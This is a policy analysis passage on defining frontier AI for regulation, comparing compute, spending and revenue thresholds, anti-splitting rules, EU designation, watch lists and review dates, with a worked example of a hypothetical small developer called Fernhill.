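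Under their approach, the law no longer has to define where one model ends and the next begins, so a developer gains nothing by renaming a model or distilling it into a smaller one. The duties can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff or dozens of small models working together. Many of the avoidance methods that worry critics of compute thresholds stop working.

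Three months earlier, LawAI had argued for a test based on models instead of companies. It told California's working group that the special problems come from the models, whose creators vary considerably. It preferred to use compute in combination with other tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company test could miss a small firm with a dangerous model, but they answer that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

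Their claim that a company threshold will need less updating is doubtful. A company whose spending quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute does, would go from $60 million to $1 billion in just over two years. So a spending threshold would also cover more companies over time without being changed, though cheaper chips alone would not push any company over it.

The main alternative to a spending threshold is a revenue threshold. a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that small and large companies must both invest heavily to build a good model, so spending doesn't distinguish them. The firm invests in start-ups and has a financial interest in the question. A revenue test has a known gap, since it misses well-funded laboratories with no sales. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 draft of the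 Great American AI Act required more than 50 million dollars of revenue even for its lightest class of developer. In the FRONTIER Act a month later, the same sponsors dropped that floor for the lightest class and kept it for the next one up.

Companies could also divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to look past such arrangements, including the common-control tests used in banking, and that evasion by so few firms would be conspicuous. An explicit rule against splitting, like the one in the Digital Markets Act, strengthens their position, but it has to be worded carefully. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates, and defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or has a similar indirect relationship to it. Read literally,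 this definition excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court would probably read it more sensibly, but a developer could still contest it.

A rule against splitting also does not cover a company that builds many small models because they work well together, since its aim is not to evade regulation.

### Designation, watch lists and review dates

The EU guards against coverage that is too wide or too narrow by making its presumption rebuttable and allowing officials to designate smaller models. But which models the category covers then depends on what officials have time to examine. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models.

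Controlling frontier models without defining them is worse than using an imperfect definition, because a developer can hardly show that it falls outside a category nobody has described. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". CSIS reports that a federal directive in June blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

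The FRONTIER Act would create a legal procedure for such decisions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The power would apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model below that threshold.

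A watch list, like Ofcom's list of emerging Category 1 services, makes it harder for companies to stay just below a threshold unnoticed. It places little burden on companies, but the regulator needs figures from developers below the threshold, who have no duty to notify it. The EU could build a list from the documentation it already requires for general-purpose models. A list can also become a substitute for action if officials keep adding names and never change the threshold.

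A duty to review the definition on a fixed date ensures that drift is examined, but it doesn't guarantee a change. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, obliges the Commission to amend its thresholds "when necessary" and sets no date. The FRONTIER Act sets one, but its reviews can only raise the thresholds. LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and expects legislators to leave it out unless someone champions it. Congress could go further and require a final rule, not just a report, by a deadline.

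### A small developer with a strong model

Imagine a company called Fernhill. It downloads a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and released openly. Fernhill uses 10^24 operations to generate private training data from that model and 7 × 10^24 to train a small model, a total of 8 × 10^24. The small model performs about as well as the best models of eight months earlier. Fernhill earned 60 million dollars last year and spent 450 million on AI development, bringing its three-year total for AI development to 1.1 billion. It has 12,000 registered business users in the EU.

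| Option | How it applies to Fernhill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line of 10^26 | Its model used less than a tenth of that | Outside |
| Fixed line of 10^25 | Its model falls 20 per cent short | Outside |
| A tenth of the largest known run | The line is about 5 × 10^25 | Outside |
| No more than a year behind the best | It is eight months behind | Covered until the gap reaches a year |
| Revenue above $500 million | It earned $60 million | Outside |
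| Spending above $1 billion a year | It spent $450 million | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | It passes the revenue and spending tests for a large developer but has trained no frontier model | Outside |
| EU designation | Test results and 12,000 business users support a decision | Covered if the Commission acts |
| Watch list at 75 per cent of the EU line | The list starts at 7.5 × 10^24 | Listed, with no extra duties |
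| Rule against splitting | It has divided nothing | No effect |
| Review on a fixed date | Officials could lower the line, if the law allows it | Covered only by a later rule |

Only the capability test and designation cover Fernhill directly, and both require someone to examine the model. Stricter counting would probably not help, because although Casper and colleagues would count the training of a teacher model, they exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others.

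The result changes if Fernhill trained the large model itself. California would then treat Fernhill as a frontier developer with light duties, though its transparency reports would not have to cover the small model. Under the accounting that Casper and colleagues propose, the small model's total would rise to 3.08 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that would go further, applying duties to all the risky activities of any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26. Under that rule, neither Fernhill's size nor the way it counted the small model would matter.

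Whether the original Fernhill should be in the category depends on what its model can do. The extra duties would achieve little if the model merely writes good software, but if it could help cause a catastrophe, the developer's small size doesn't make it any safer. This favours designation over a lower compute threshold, which would bring in every other developer at the same scale.

Designation would in turn break down if there were hundreds of Fernhills. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for a world in which dangerous models are widespread even far behind the frontier. They argue that strict controls on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They would invest massively in helping critical infrastructure withstand attacks that use AI, partly by deploying the strongest models for defence.
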